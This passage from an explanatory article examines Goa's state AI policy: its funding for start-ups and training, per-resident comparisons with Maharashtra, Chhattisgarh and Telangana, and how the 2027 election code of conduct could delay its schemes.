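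The draft also reserved some government work for start-ups, but only in "low-risk" pilots. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the most valuable problems, such as diagnosing patients or screening benefit claims, which are high-risk under the draft's definition. A start-up that wants to work on those would have to meet the same conditions as a large supplier. The state could help by paying for the impact assessment.

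Initial funding is small. Start-ups and small firms would share about ₹2 crore in the next quarter. If a pilot cost ₹20 lakh, ten pilots would leave nothing for the guesthouses. The draft also included a longer-term incentive, which would refund the state's part of goods and services tax for seven years to companies that open research centres with at least 50 Goan employees. This incentive does not appear in either account of the final policy.

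### Goa and other states

Several states had dedicated AI policies before Goa, including Maharashtra, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Odisha, according to Business Standard. States' published figures are hard to compare because some states count government spending and others count the private investment they hope to attract.

Bisht's *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy, Eyes ₹10,000 Cr Investments* reports that Maharashtra wants to attract more than ₹10,000 crore in investment and create 1.5 lakh (150,000) jobs by 2031. The state also plans five "AI innovation cities" and six centres of excellence. None of this shows what the state itself will spend, so comparing the ₹10,000 crore with Goa's ₹250 crore would be misleading.

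Chhattisgarh, a poorer state in central India, is easier to compare. Its cabinet approved a ₹500 crore AI mission in August, according to IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026). The mission would set up 100 data labs and five centres of excellence, support more than 300 start-ups, and train six lakh students and 1.5 lakh government employees.

The table below uses the 2011 census for every state. The draft supplies Telangana's training target.

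| State | Residents | Government outlay | Outlay per resident | People to be trained | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa | 1.46 million | ₹250 crore | About ₹1,710 | 50,000 by 2030 | 3.4% |
| Chhattisgarh | 25.5 million | ₹500 crore | About ₹200 | 7.5 lakh | 2.9% |
| Telangana | 35.0 million | Unclear | Unclear | 5 lakh by 2027 | 1.4% |
| Maharashtra | 112.4 million | Unclear | Unclear | 2 lakh | 0.2% |

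Goa plans to spend almost nine times as much per resident as Chhattisgarh. That ratio exaggerates the difference in what residents will get, because many costs, such as building a complaints system or a Konkani model, are about the same for 1.5 million people as for 25 million. The total budget limits what a state can build, and Goa's is half of Chhattisgarh's.

Comparing budgets per trainee is fairer, because training costs rise with the number of learners. Chhattisgarh's whole mission budget comes to less than ₹7,000 for each person it wants to train, even if it spends nothing on labs. Goa's skills share alone comes to ₹30,000 a person. Chhattisgarh's courses will probably be very short, while Goa can afford longer ones. But one in five of Chhattisgarh's trainees would be a government employee, a group that Goa's November release leaves out.

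Maharashtra aims to train 200,000 people, but it would have to train about 3.9 million to match the share of residents Goa plans to train. Goa's plan isn't necessarily better, because Maharashtra also has a target for jobs, which are closer to what people want from training. However, a government can easily claim credit for jobs that companies would have created anyway.

Maharashtra is further ahead in administering its policy. In late October it set up three tiers of panels to oversee the policy and approve incentives, Deccan Chronicle reported. Goa's draft includes an advisory council, but the November release doesn't mention it, and it is unclear who will decide which Goan firms get money. Publishing the selection criteria and the names of the chosen firms would matter more in Goa than in a large state, because officials and applicants are more likely to know each other.

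Maharashtra's experience also suggests how long this can take. Its cabinet had approved the policy by early May, judging by StartupTalky's *Maharashtra Cabinet Clears AI Policy, Eyes INR 10,000 Crore Inflows*, which described Goa's May consultation as still to come. The panels followed nearly six months later, and the same delay in Goa would last until May 2027. Maharashtra has 77 times as many residents as Goa but got its policy through cabinet more than six months earlier, although Goa's draft had claimed "agility" as the state's advantage over larger ones.

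### Since the launch

The state has taken few steps under the policy. The four start-up schemes it added in early November belong to the separate Goa Startup Policy 2025. They pay between ₹20,000 and ₹1 lakh a year and should reach 130 start-ups, according to The Navhind Times' *Four new schemes to give fillip to startups* (2026). The maximum might cover a small firm's software subscriptions, but not a programmer's salary. If all 130 start-ups received it, the schemes would cost ₹1.3 crore a year.

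An AI start-up might qualify under both policies. The government should clarify whether a company can claim the same expense under both, since it would be easy to do so by mistake when the two policies come from the same department.

Announcements about separate projects also continued, including the health minister's plans for Goa Medical College and the drive to collect Konkani data. Neither is evidence that the policy has changed how departments choose or check AI systems.

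Public reaction is harder to judge because Business Standard's launch report quotes nobody and the November press release quotes only Sawant and Khaunte. Outsiders also have little to react to while the final text is missing. A privacy group, for example, can't tell whether a safeguard has been weakened or strengthened until it can read the clause.

### The election

The assembly's term ends in March 2027, so India's election rules will soon affect the policy. The Model Code of Conduct applies from the day the Election Commission announces the polling dates until the election is over. During that time, ministers may not announce new grants or promise new projects. The commission enforces the code even though it is not a statute, and governments generally comply.

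The commission's guidance allows work that has already started on the ground to continue. It also allows a benefit scheme to continue if officials had identified the recipients by name before the code took effect. A department that wants to start something new must ask permission, usually through a committee led by the state's top civil servant.

The commission announced the dates of Goa's last assembly election on 8 January 2022. An announcement on a similar date in 2027 would come seven weeks after the cabinet approved the five schemes. The code would then cover most of January to March, probably the quarter for which Khaunte promised ₹10 crore.

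The effect would differ between programmes. A training course that began in December could carry on, and so could a school lab that workers were already installing. The small-firms scheme is more exposed, because the state couldn't normally add new recipients until after the vote. If the department hasn't chosen its first firms by early January, few are likely to get help before the financial year ends. If the government hasn't notified the policy by then, it may need the commission's permission to publish it.

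This tempts the state to choose 200 firms in a hurry. Companies that already know the department would probably have an advantage in a rushed selection, and the list would look like a pre-election favour even if every firm deserved the help. Starting with a few dozen firms chosen by published criteria would be safer, although the state would then spend less than it promised.

The next assembly will have to approve most of the remaining money, which is at least ₹200 crore, or 80% of the outlay. A new government could also replace the policy. The training programmes are popular with politicians of all kinds, including Lourenco, the independent member behind the March resolution. A new government might well keep them, but the safeguards have no such obvious supporters in the assembly.

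Schools have the least time to wait for the election result. The 2027–28 school year begins within months of the election, and teachers have to be trained and lessons chosen before it starts.
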